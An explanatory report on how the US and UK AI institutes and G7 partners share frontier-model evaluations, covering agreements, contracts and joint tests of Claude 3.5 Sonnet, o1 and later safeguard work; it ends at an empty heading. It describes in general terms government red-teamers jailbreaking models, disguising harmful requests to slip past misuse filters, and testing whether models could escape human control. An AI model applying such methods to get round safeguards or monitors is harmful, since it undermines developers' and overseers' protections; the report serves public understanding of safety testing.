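# How the US, the UK and the G7 share AI model evaluations and set common safety standards, and how more countries could join

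## What do governments share when they share an evaluation?

Governments share AI evaluations when one country's testers tell another's what they have learned about an advanced AI model. The United States and the United Kingdom have had a written understanding to do this since 2024. Two public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do the testing. In 2026 the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of seven large democracies, and several pairs of allies adopted the same aim, while the US government twice restricted other countries' access to American models. American companies make most of the strongest models, so other governments depend on those companies, and to some extent on the US government, to learn about these models.

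### What a test involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its protections work. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model can carry out a multi-step cyberattack. Its testers build a cyber range, a closed network of computers that imitates a company's. They give the model a way to type commands and a goal, such as reaching a file on a protected server. To reach the file, the model has to scan the network, find a weak machine, break in, steal a password and move to the next machine. The testers record how far it gets. A single run proves little, because a model may fail once and succeed the next time. In the tests behind the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, each model normally attempted each task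 ten times.

The score also depends on the tester. Elicitation means the prompts, tools and computing effort that a tester uses to bring out a model's full ability. A model that makes no progress on the range with only a command line may succeed with a larger computing budget and a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it use tools or split a goal into parts. On SWE-bench, a public set of programming problems, the AI Security Institute found that the best scaffolds of late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent over the strongest model with minimal help. The institute accepts that its own tests may underestimate what models can do. A government that receives only a low score therefore cannot tell whether the model is weak or the elicitation was inadequate.

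Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. They interfere with capability tests, because when a model refuses a task, testers can't tell whether it could have done it. Testers therefore prefer a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, and they test the safeguards separately by trying to get round them. AISI has managed to get round the safeguards in every system it has tested, but some take much more effort than others. Of two models released six months apart, one took its experts 40 times as much effort as the other for certain kinds of malicious request.

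Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases the model. It gives the developer time to fix what the testers find, and it gives a government some warning before the public, including attackers, can use the model. Test results go out of date quickly. AISI's published figures stop in October 2025, when models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. By April 2026, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, Anthropic had announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. If a government gets an ally's results six months late, the model tested may no longer be at the frontier.

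### From test software to the model itself

A promise to share evaluations can cover anything from free software to the model itself. The five kinds of material below are listed, for convenience, roughly from least to most sensitive, but governments classify secrets in their own ways.

A government can share the test methods and software it writes without a developer's permission. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lets anyone use and build on Inspect, one of its evaluation tools, for free. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. Recipients can use such material to run their own tests on any model they can access. Test questions are riskier to share. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and it keeps its chemistry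 and biology question sets, each with more than 280 questions, private. Leaked questions also lose their value, because the next model may have trained on the answers.

**Summary scores** reduce a test to a figure or a sentence. For example, AISI estimates that the length of cyber task a model can complete unaided doubles about every eight months. Government and developer share control of these scores. The government calculates them, but it gets access to the model on terms the developer has accepted, and many of the findings reach the public through the developer's own documents. When AISI published its trends, it pooled the results and did not set out to compare named models or companies. The "system cards" that companies issue with new models are more specific. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's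 Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. A recipient of summary scores can follow a trend and pick out a model that deserves a closer look, but has to trust the figures.

**Full results** give the recipient the score for each task, the number of attempts, the elicitation methods, and the weak points in the safeguards. Its experts can judge whether the first team tried hard enough, repeat the parts that look odd, and warn a bank or a power company about a particular kind of attack. Control is again joint, but tighter, because an account of how to defeat a product's safeguards is both a commercial secret and a security risk. Outsiders cannot see what the contracts allow. The US administration has not disclosed the details of its agreements with developers, and Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a web page section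 about three of them without explanation. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists companies, national security partners and "international counterparts" among those with whom AISI's findings are used, but does not specify how much detail each receives.

A transcript records everything the model wrote and did during a test. It is the best evidence short of running the test again, because a reader can see whether the model really broke into a server, found a shortcut the testers had not intended, or stopped because a tool crashed. Transcripts can also be dangerous. AISI has had models write step-by-step laboratory instructions for biological work with both peaceful and harmful uses, and confirmed in a real laboratory that some of the instructions were feasible. A transcript of such a test could give a reader usable instructions for dangerous work, and one from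 a successful cyber test may contain a working attack on software that nobody has yet repaired. Both the government and the developer have reason to withhold this material, and a recipient would need secure systems and vetted staff to handle it.

**Access to the model** lets a recipient run its own tests instead of relying on another government's findings. Access ranges from an ordinary customer account, to a version without safeguards, to a copy of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which would let the recipient run the model without the developer. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give American testers models with few or no safeguards, on terms similar to those Anthropic and OpenAI accepted in 2024. The developer decides who gets access, but its home government can overrule it, as the US did when it put export controls on Mythos and Fable.

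Most of this doesn't apply to open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights and any government with enough computing power can test them without asking. CAISI has done so with two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. An ally's cooperation matters most for closed models, which are mostly American.

### The two institutes

The UK founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" and set out a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse (Government Technology, *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*). The institute still tests for more than these risks, including how well models work without supervision, whether they could copy themselves or otherwise escape human control, and how they influence their users.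 In its first two years it studied more than 30 frontier systems.

Responsibility for AISI passes from the science and technology department to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* of July 2026. AISI has £66 million a year. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said it has "over a hundred" technical experts and promised it a significant role in work on technical standards.

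CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and the title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described it as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes President Trump's campaign to get Americans to call AI "Super Intelligence". The centre is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older initials are still used, even on its own web page.

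According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's duties are to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign systems for hidden weaknesses and malign influence. It coordinates with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others on more sensitive work. It also represents the US abroad, with instructions "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". Britain's main testing partner is therefore also responsible for resisting rules that Britain or others might base on the tests.

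The American centre is much smaller than AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, gives its allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer also counts a year's share of a temporary loan, which brings the centre's funding to about $15 million and makes AISI's almost six times as large. It reports that AISI has more than three times the staff. In a June budget request, NIST proposed raising spending on the centre from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, but a House bill of the same month would provide only $20 million. The centre also has no permanent leader. The White House removed one director in April 2026 after four days, the next resigned within months, and the head of NIST is standing in.

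In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and Senator Budd's office (2026) raised the matter in a letter to two senior White House officials. The Associated Press found in November that publication had still not resumed, although an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released in mid-June, did appear on the centre's page. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the findings will be edited for political reasons, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre money and influence.

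Governments may share material with allies without disclosing it publicly. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) stated that AISI was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The two governments were therefore cooperating in some way, but the statement does not specify which of the five kinds of material they shared.

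Neither institute can make a company hand over a model. AISI has no regulatory powers. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, no statute sets out its duties, and neither companies nor other federal agencies have to act on its advice. The bill in the House would write CAISI's present role into law, and draft text from the House Science Committee (2026) would let the commerce secretary study whether to make it a separate agency. The administration finished a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but that too is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the text was still unpublished. Developers therefore have a say in what the two governments tell each other, since a company that disliked where its test results were going could decline to supply its next model.

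### The G7 and the force of an agreement

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. A different member chairs it each year and sets much of the agenda. Its agreements have no legal effect until each member acts at home, so a G7 text on evaluations reaches testing laboratories only if national governments pass it on.

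An agreement between states on AI testing can take three main forms. One is a political declaration, which announces shared aims. It is quick to draft, and companies can sign alongside governments, as some did with the Paris Call on AI safety and security of 9 November 2026. A signatory that ignores it damages its reputation but faces no other penalty.

A memorandum of understanding is usually more practical than a treaty. It can name the offices that will deal with each other, the information they mean to exchange and how they will protect it, but it is a statement of intent and creates no legal obligation. It therefore normally refers to "participants" who "will" do things, rather than the "parties" who "shall" do them in a treaty. The US-UK arrangement on AI testing is a memorandum of this kind.

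A treaty binds states under international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to carry out a treaty in good faith. It defines a treaty by its substance rather than its title, so a document titled "memorandum" can occasionally be binding. Treaties can require states to disclose information and accept inspections. For example, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare certain chemicals and facilities and admit international inspectors. Treaties take time, since most need domestic approval before they take effect.

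The difference between a memorandum and a treaty may hardly matter for everyday exchange between testers who trust each other. It matters once governments' interests diverge, because a government can drop a memorandum without breaking any law. Even a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Two governments can promise each other their own methods and software, but they need the developer's consent, or a domestic law that makes consent unnecessary, to promise full results, transcripts or the model itself.

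## What have the US, the UK and their closest partners agreed in pairs?

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then UK technology secretary, signed the first US-UK agreement on testing AI models on 1 April 2024. Outsiders know this memorandum of understanding mainly from the UK government's short summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). Most later two-country agreements resemble it in using firm language about general cooperation but cautious language about the tests themselves.

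### The US-UK memorandum of 2024

Under the memorandum, the two AI institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and procedures. They also intend to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, which is the only numerical target in the summary. This target was easy to meet because the institutes did not need a developer to give them early access or remove any safeguards. By the end of 2024, they had also jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

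The other clauses are looser. The institutes intend to collaborate on technical safety research and to "explore" staff exchanges. They also intend to share information "across the breadth of their activities", but only in accordance with national laws, regulations "and contracts". UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), which records a written statement by Donelan, includes the same limit in the same words. The contracts presumably include each institute's contracts with the developers whose models it tests.

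It is less clear whether the two sides agreed to share access to models. When AISI announced the partnership, it listed "share model access" among the aims, alongside joint testing, shared research and transfers of experts. The official summary has no clause on model access. Either the full memorandum goes further than the summary, or AISI described the agreement loosely. The summary is the more careful document, so it is safer to assume that neither government promised the other access to models.

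Even a clear promise of "access" would not settle what testers could use. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a report from the London defence think tank RUSI, examined how outside testers get into advanced models. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, it found that access varies enormously between countries, companies and bilateral agreements, and that the field has no agreed vocabulary for it. One government could therefore offer "access" and mean a customer account, while its partner expected a version of the model without safeguards.

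### The technology deal of 2025

On 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed a much broader memorandum called the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technologies. The White House published the full text as *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. The two testing institutes appear in the last of eight items on AI, after joint research programmes, space and the promotion of AI exports.

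In that item the governments intend to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The institutes are to work towards best practice in metrology (the science of measurement) and in standards for AI models, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff. The wording on staff is firmer than in the 2024 summary, with "exchanging talent" in place of "explore". But the item leaves out the summary's joint test and its general commitment to share information. The AI part of the deal does not contain the word "safety".

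The deal creates no legal obligations and commits neither side to spend money. It takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. The US suspended the technology deal in December 2025. British officials blamed American demands for trade concessions outside technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* also reported that Washington had tied the deal's revival to the wider trade talks.

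Those talks restarted in February 2026, but the two sides still disagreed over Britain's online safety rules and its Digital Services Tax, a 2 per cent levy on the UK revenues of large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) described the revival on 27 October as partial and the deal's future as uncertain. On that evidence, the deal is signed but not fully in operation. Its clause on AI testing now depends on a dispute over tax and online speech that is unrelated to either institute.

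The suspension probably did little harm to the testing itself. The 2025 deal leaves existing agreements between the two governments unchanged, so the 2024 memorandum should still apply. In July 2026, seven months into the suspension, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. This is good evidence that the two teams still work together, but weaker evidence that they still jointly test the models that matter most to Britain, because no American developer had to agree to the Kimi test.

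Another US-UK AI partnership, announced in September 2026, is military. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) describes it as linking a Ministry of Defence taskforce with the Pentagon's digital and AI office to develop systems that both countries' forces can use.

### Canada and the Five Eyes channel

Britain's first AI safety agreement with Canada, the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), dates from 20 May 2024 and has some of the firmest language of any of these documents. Britain "will share" with Canada's institute its priority access to the AI Research Resource, a British public computing facility, for the two institutes' joint research. The governments "will" also put measures in place to help staff move between the institutes and regularly exchange information about their work on standards. At the time, the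 governments were still working towards a full memorandum.

The two governments renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

- **Standards.** The two countries will collaborate on interoperable standards, meaning standards compatible enough for each country to recognise security practices that follow the other's. They will also look for areas where common international standards are most needed.
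- **Information.** They will improve their arrangements for sharing it, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".
- **Technical work.** They will establish regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The language on staff exchanges is weaker than in 2024, when the governments committed to putting measures in place. Exchanges may have been harder to arrange than the governments expected, or the drafters may have been more careful the second time. The announcement does not mention shared computing.

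The most distinctive part of the renewal is the reference to Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members have exchanged secret material since the 1940s. They already have secure networks, vetted staff and compatible rules for classified documents, which most AI institutes would have to develop from scratch. If British testers found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they could send Canada the details through Five Eyes channels instead of by ordinary email.

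A government that receives intelligence through this channel normally needs the originator's permission to pass it on, which makes reports harder to publish or to share with countries outside Five Eyes. Those countries include four G7 members, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. The British and Canadian governments also have not defined "sensitive reporting", and their announcement does not oblige either government to send the other any particular finding.

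### Australia, Japan and other partners

Australia and the UK signed a memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026, while Australia was still setting up its AI Safety Institute. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says the two countries "aim to" share information on capabilities, risks and good testing practice, do joint research, and support the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government AI institutes. The UK government's press release, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, says more firmly that the institutes "will" share insights and that the agreement will "open the door" to staff exchanges. Neither document mentions joint tests or access to models. The agreement may still suit a new institute, which needs to learn how to test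 before it can make much use of a model.

In October 2025 the US signed agreements with Japan and South Korea modelled on its technology deal with the UK. The text published by Japan's Cabinet Office (2025) includes a clause on "advancing and refocusing" the partnership between CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute. As in the British version, the institutes are to work on measurement, standards and understanding advanced models. But the Japanese clause adds the study of AI in particular industries "to drive continued AI adoption". The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) presents this as part of a plan to advance American interests through coordinated AI exports. The White House used nearly the same words about Korea's institute, according to the news report *US signs collaboration agreements with Japan and South Korea*. Neither deal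 is legally binding, as McKenzie points out in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (2025).

In February 2024, the UK's AISI also agreed to do safety research with Inria, France's national institute for digital science. Singapore signed cooperation agreements on AI safety with the UK and the EU in November 2024, and the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI on 30 June 2026.

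The table compares the agreements whose terms are best known.

| Parties | Date | What they share | Firmness of wording | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK, memorandum | 1 April 2024 | Test methods, research, information on all activities, at least one joint test | "Intend to"; "explore" for staff exchanges | Official summary |
| UK and Canada | 20 May 2024 | Computing time, testing expertise, information on standards | "Will share" for computing time | Official notice |
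| US and UK, technology deal | 18 September 2025 | Measurement practice, understanding of advanced models, staff | "Intend to"; expressly non-binding; suspended in December 2025 | Full text |
| US and Japan | October 2025 | Measurement practice, understanding of advanced models and their uses in industry | "Advancing and refocusing"; non-binding | Full text |
| UK and Australia | 25 May 2026 | Information on capabilities and risks, testing practice, joint research | "Aim to" | Official overview |
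| UK and Canada, renewal | 13 October 2026 | Information on capabilities, risks and methods; sensitive reports through Five Eyes | "Will" for regular exchanges; "exploring" for coordinated evaluations | Official announcement |

### Which words commit a government

None of these verbs creates a legal duty, but some make it easier to tell when a government has not followed through. If Britain says it "will share" computing time and Canada's researchers get none, Britain has clearly not done what it said it would. "Intend to" and "aim to" express only a present purpose, so a government that does not follow through can say that circumstances changed. "Explore" is the weakest, because two officials can fulfil it by discussing coordinated evaluations once and deciding against them.

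How specific a commitment is matters as much as how firmly it is worded. The phrase "intend to" is weak, but when it is followed by "at least one joint testing exercise", anyone can check whether the exercise took place. It is much harder to tell whether two governments have failed to "enhance" their information-sharing arrangements.

The firmest promise is Britain's offer to give Canada time on a public computing facility. Britain could make it because the government owns the facility and no company had to approve. Coordinated evaluations of closed models need a developer's cooperation, and the two governments said only that they were "exploring" these. The need for company approval can't fully explain the difference, since governments also control their own staff and are cautious about exchanging them, but it fits the way the institutes obtain the models they test.

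### The contracts underneath

Each institute makes its own arrangements with developers. In the US, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, dated 5 May 2026, let the government evaluate models before and after release and allow testing in classified environments. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Experts from across the US government can take part. The announcement mentions "information-sharing" but does not say whether foreign governments may receive any of the information.

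Britain's AISI also has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* reported in April 2026. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. It also announced a partnership with Microsoft on high-risk capabilities and safeguards, on the same day CAISI announced its own. AISI's blog has no similar announcement about xAI, though the institute may not publicise every agreement.

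Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased model and finds a reliable way round its safeguards, and British officials want the details. Whether CAISI can share them depends on its contract with the developer. If the contract allows sharing with allied institutes, CAISI can send the findings. If it requires consent, CAISI has to ask, and the company may refuse or may want to fix the weakness first. If it forbids onward sharing, the 2024 memorandum doesn't change that, because the two institutes intended to share only what their contracts allow. Findings from a classified test could go only to people with the right clearance, even if the developer had no objection.

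CAISI could still send AISI the test method, which belongs to the government. AISI could then run the test itself if it has its own agreement with the same company and the company gives it a comparable version of the model. Otherwise AISI could wait for the public release, but by then the warning would have lost much of its value. Sharing is easiest when a developer works with both institutes and agrees to a joint test from the start, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2024.

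Sharing findings with a third country is harder. If AISI wanted to pass a finding about an American model to Canada or Australia, its contract with the developer would apply. If the finding had come from CAISI, AISI would probably need American permission as well. Five Eyes gives the three governments a secure way to send such material, but they would still need the developer's consent.

Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, because the contracts' terms on onward sharing are not public. Testing arrangements were already secretive in early 2024, when Donelan would not name the models that AISI was evaluating, citing commercial sensitivity, according to The Logic's *Canada and U.K. are allies, not rivals, on AI*. Changes to the contracts can also alter what a memorandum covers in practice while its wording stays the same. When CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI,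 it may have widened or narrowed what it can tell Britain without either government having to amend the 2024 memorandum.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI can no longer take its early access to new models for granted. None of the published US-UK clauses protects that access from the American government, so the White House broke no published promise when it asked developers in September 2026 to hold new models back from AISI. The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

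## How do two governments test one model together, and what have they found?

Under the 2024 memorandum, the American and British institutes jointly tested two American models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published both tests and described their procedure in unusual detail. The tests date from late 2024, when CAISI and AISI were still called the US and UK AI Safety Institutes.

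### The steps of a joint test

A joint test begins when the developer gives both institutes access to an unreleased model for a limited period. When the American institute signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, NIST said it planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration with" its British partner.

The institutes then choose which kinds of risk, or "domains", to cover. In 2024 they mostly tested the same domains, each with its own tasks, rather than dividing the domains between them. The two teams discussed their methods and what the results meant. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) called this "parallel" testing. In a pilot exercise that the two institutes ran with Singapore that autumn, their experts met weekly, according to NIST, and they may have worked in a similar way on the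 Anthropic and OpenAI models.

Each institute next runs its own tests. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, staff first tried the tests on a set of practice tasks (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They read the results by hand, looking for problems that might limit the model's performance, such as a confusing prompt or a tool that crashed. They fixed these problems, then ran the full set. With o1, some problems remained after the full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again.

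In many of the tests, the model works as an agent, meaning it uses software tools to take a series of steps towards a goal. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task and the tools. The model replies with an action, such as a command to list the files on a server. The software runs the command on an isolated virtual computer and adds the output to the next prompt. This continues until the model finishes or reaches a limit, which was 100 messages in the American cyber tests.

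After the runs, the institutes compare their findings and send them to the developer. They did this before the model's release in both 2024 tests. The published reports do not include the companies' replies.

Finally, the institutes decide what to publish. The results for Anthropic's model appeared four weeks after its release on 22 October 2024, and those for OpenAI's o1 appeared 13 days after its release on 5 December. The companies therefore had an early warning that the public did not get. AISI also withheld its biology findings on both models.

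### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024

The first test covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* compares the model with three that were already available: the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

Both institutes tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. CAISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. AISI used 47 challenges, of which 15 were public and 32 were written privately by experts. AISI graded its challenges by the skill they required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, while an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional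 security experience. The model had ten attempts at each challenge and solved it if at least one succeeded.

The upgraded model solved 32.5 per cent of CAISI's 40 Cybench challenges, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model. It solved 90 per cent of AISI's 29 non-expert challenges, against 82 per cent, and 36 per cent of AISI's 14 apprentice challenges, against 29 per cent. The gaps on Cybench and at apprentice level each amount to one challenge. Neither institute had good evidence that the upgrade made the model much better or worse at hacking.

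AISI's staff also worked through some of the challenges the model had failed, giving it hints or correcting its course. On one of the hardest, US AISI and UK AISI found that the model could consistently identify two of the three weaknesses but could not complete the core of the attack, even with help. This kind of test is slower than an automated one, but it gives a better idea of what a skilled attacker could do with the model.

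CAISI tested the model's biology skills with 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public question set about practical laboratory research. None of the questions tested knowledge of biological weapons. The model did worse than human experts at planning cloning experiments, troubleshooting laboratory procedures and reading scientific figures, and about as well as them at reading tables. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, it scored below the experts unaided but slightly above them when CAISI gave it programming tools.

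CAISI also gave the model nine tasks in which it had to improve another machine-learning model. It averaged 57 per cent on a scale where 0 per cent means no improvement and 100 per cent matches the best human result. The older Sonnet averaged 48 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. AISI tested the model on 14 of its own tasks in software engineering, AI development and general reasoning.

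The clearest result was that both institutes could get past the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests that it should refuse. CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks and succeeded in most cases. AISI added some of its own and could succeed routinely. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, saw significant shortcomings in both the safeguards and the biology results. The evidence for this is stronger for safeguards, where two separate tests agreed, than for biology, where the questions covered ordinary research skills.

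The institutes warned readers not to treat any of the results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate for release. They had little time to test it and spent far less on each task than hiring a person would cost. They had also tuned their software for Anthropic's models, so the comparisons with OpenAI's models may be unfair.

### OpenAI's o1, December 2024

The second test used most of the same tasks but did not cover safeguards. The institutes received a version of o1 that lacked some of the protections planned for release, so testing its safeguards would have revealed little about the public product. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that experts from the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped CAISI with the cyberattack tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the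 Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

The table gives the main scores from both tests, with the best comparison model's score in brackets. The comparison models differ between the columns because the upgraded Sonnet was a comparison model for o1.

| Test | Run by | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | CAISI | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
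| Cyber challenges, non-expert level | AISI | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Cyber challenges, apprentice level | AISI | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models | CAISI | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | AISI | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | AISI | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Compared with other models, o1 did better on CAISI's cyber challenges than on AISI's. On CAISI's, it solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three that none of them could, all involving cryptography (the making and breaking of codes). On AISI's, it scored below the upgraded Sonnet at both levels, though AISI judged the difference between the two models to be within the margin of error in the main skills it tested. The most likely explanation is that o1 was better at cryptography but not at hacking in general.

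US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give o1's score on the apprentice-level challenges as 46 per cent in the opening summary of their technical report but 36 per cent in the detailed results. The official overview also uses 36. The upgraded Sonnet's score on these challenges rose from 36 per cent in November to 46 per cent in December, although the model had not changed. AISI counted 14 challenges at this level in November and 13 in December. With so few challenges, a small change in the set or a little luck can move a score by ten points.

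The tested version of o1 also often made mistakes when calling tools or formatting its answers. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but they still thought a better-optimised version might do better on many of the tests. The tested version's low software score may therefore partly reflect these mistakes.

CAISI tested biology more extensively than it had in November. Given one try at each question, o1 did worse than human experts in four of the five subjects and about as well as they did in the fifth, reading tables. But o1 matched the experts on cloning when CAISI took its most common answer from 20 tries. CAISI also rewrote some sequence questions so that models had to produce an answer instead of choosing one from a list. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice versions had made the models look better than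 they were.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the 2024 tasks would be too easy to measure a current model. In 2024 both models failed every apprentice-level task in planning and carrying out a cyberattack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the best American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. The institutes estimate that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network has no defenders, so the result does not mean that a model could do the same to a well-protected company.

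### Testing safeguards with the developers in 2025

In 2025 the institutes' published work with American developers moved from one-off tests to long collaborations on safeguards. UK AISI says this work is meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers make their systems more secure. Most of the public detail comes from the companies, which chose what to disclose and had an interest in showing that the work went well.

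Each institute examined a different subject in its work with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software on a person's behalf. CAISI had early access to the product and tested it again after release. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

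AISI concentrated on safeguards against biological misuse. Its testing began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and access to the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The teams met about once a week. When AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the system and AISI tested it again. AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, mostly ways for harmful material to get past OpenAI's monitoring. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to retrain its filters or change how it enforced its policies.

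By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its experts could still get round them, but only with sophisticated techniques and after many failed attempts. Those attempts would probably have led OpenAI to ban an ordinary user. AISI also had information and privileges that a real attacker would lack, so its success doesn't show how easily an outsider could do the same.

Both institutes worked with Anthropic to test the same filters, which detect attempts to get harmful answers from a model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the institutes received several versions, including some before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found various ways to disguise a harmful request so that the filters missed it. Anthropic fixed individual weaknesses and, in one case, redesigned the safeguards to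 address a whole class of them. When it published its account in September 2025, it was still using a recent finding to make improvements.

NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes the American work as done "in partnership with" AISI. The companies' accounts support this more clearly for Anthropic than for OpenAI, where the two institutes worked on separate problems. The accounts also show a benefit of repeated testing, which let the institutes check whether a fix worked. In the 2024 tests, the institutes reported on a model only once, shortly before its release.

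### Kimi K3 and the tests of 2026

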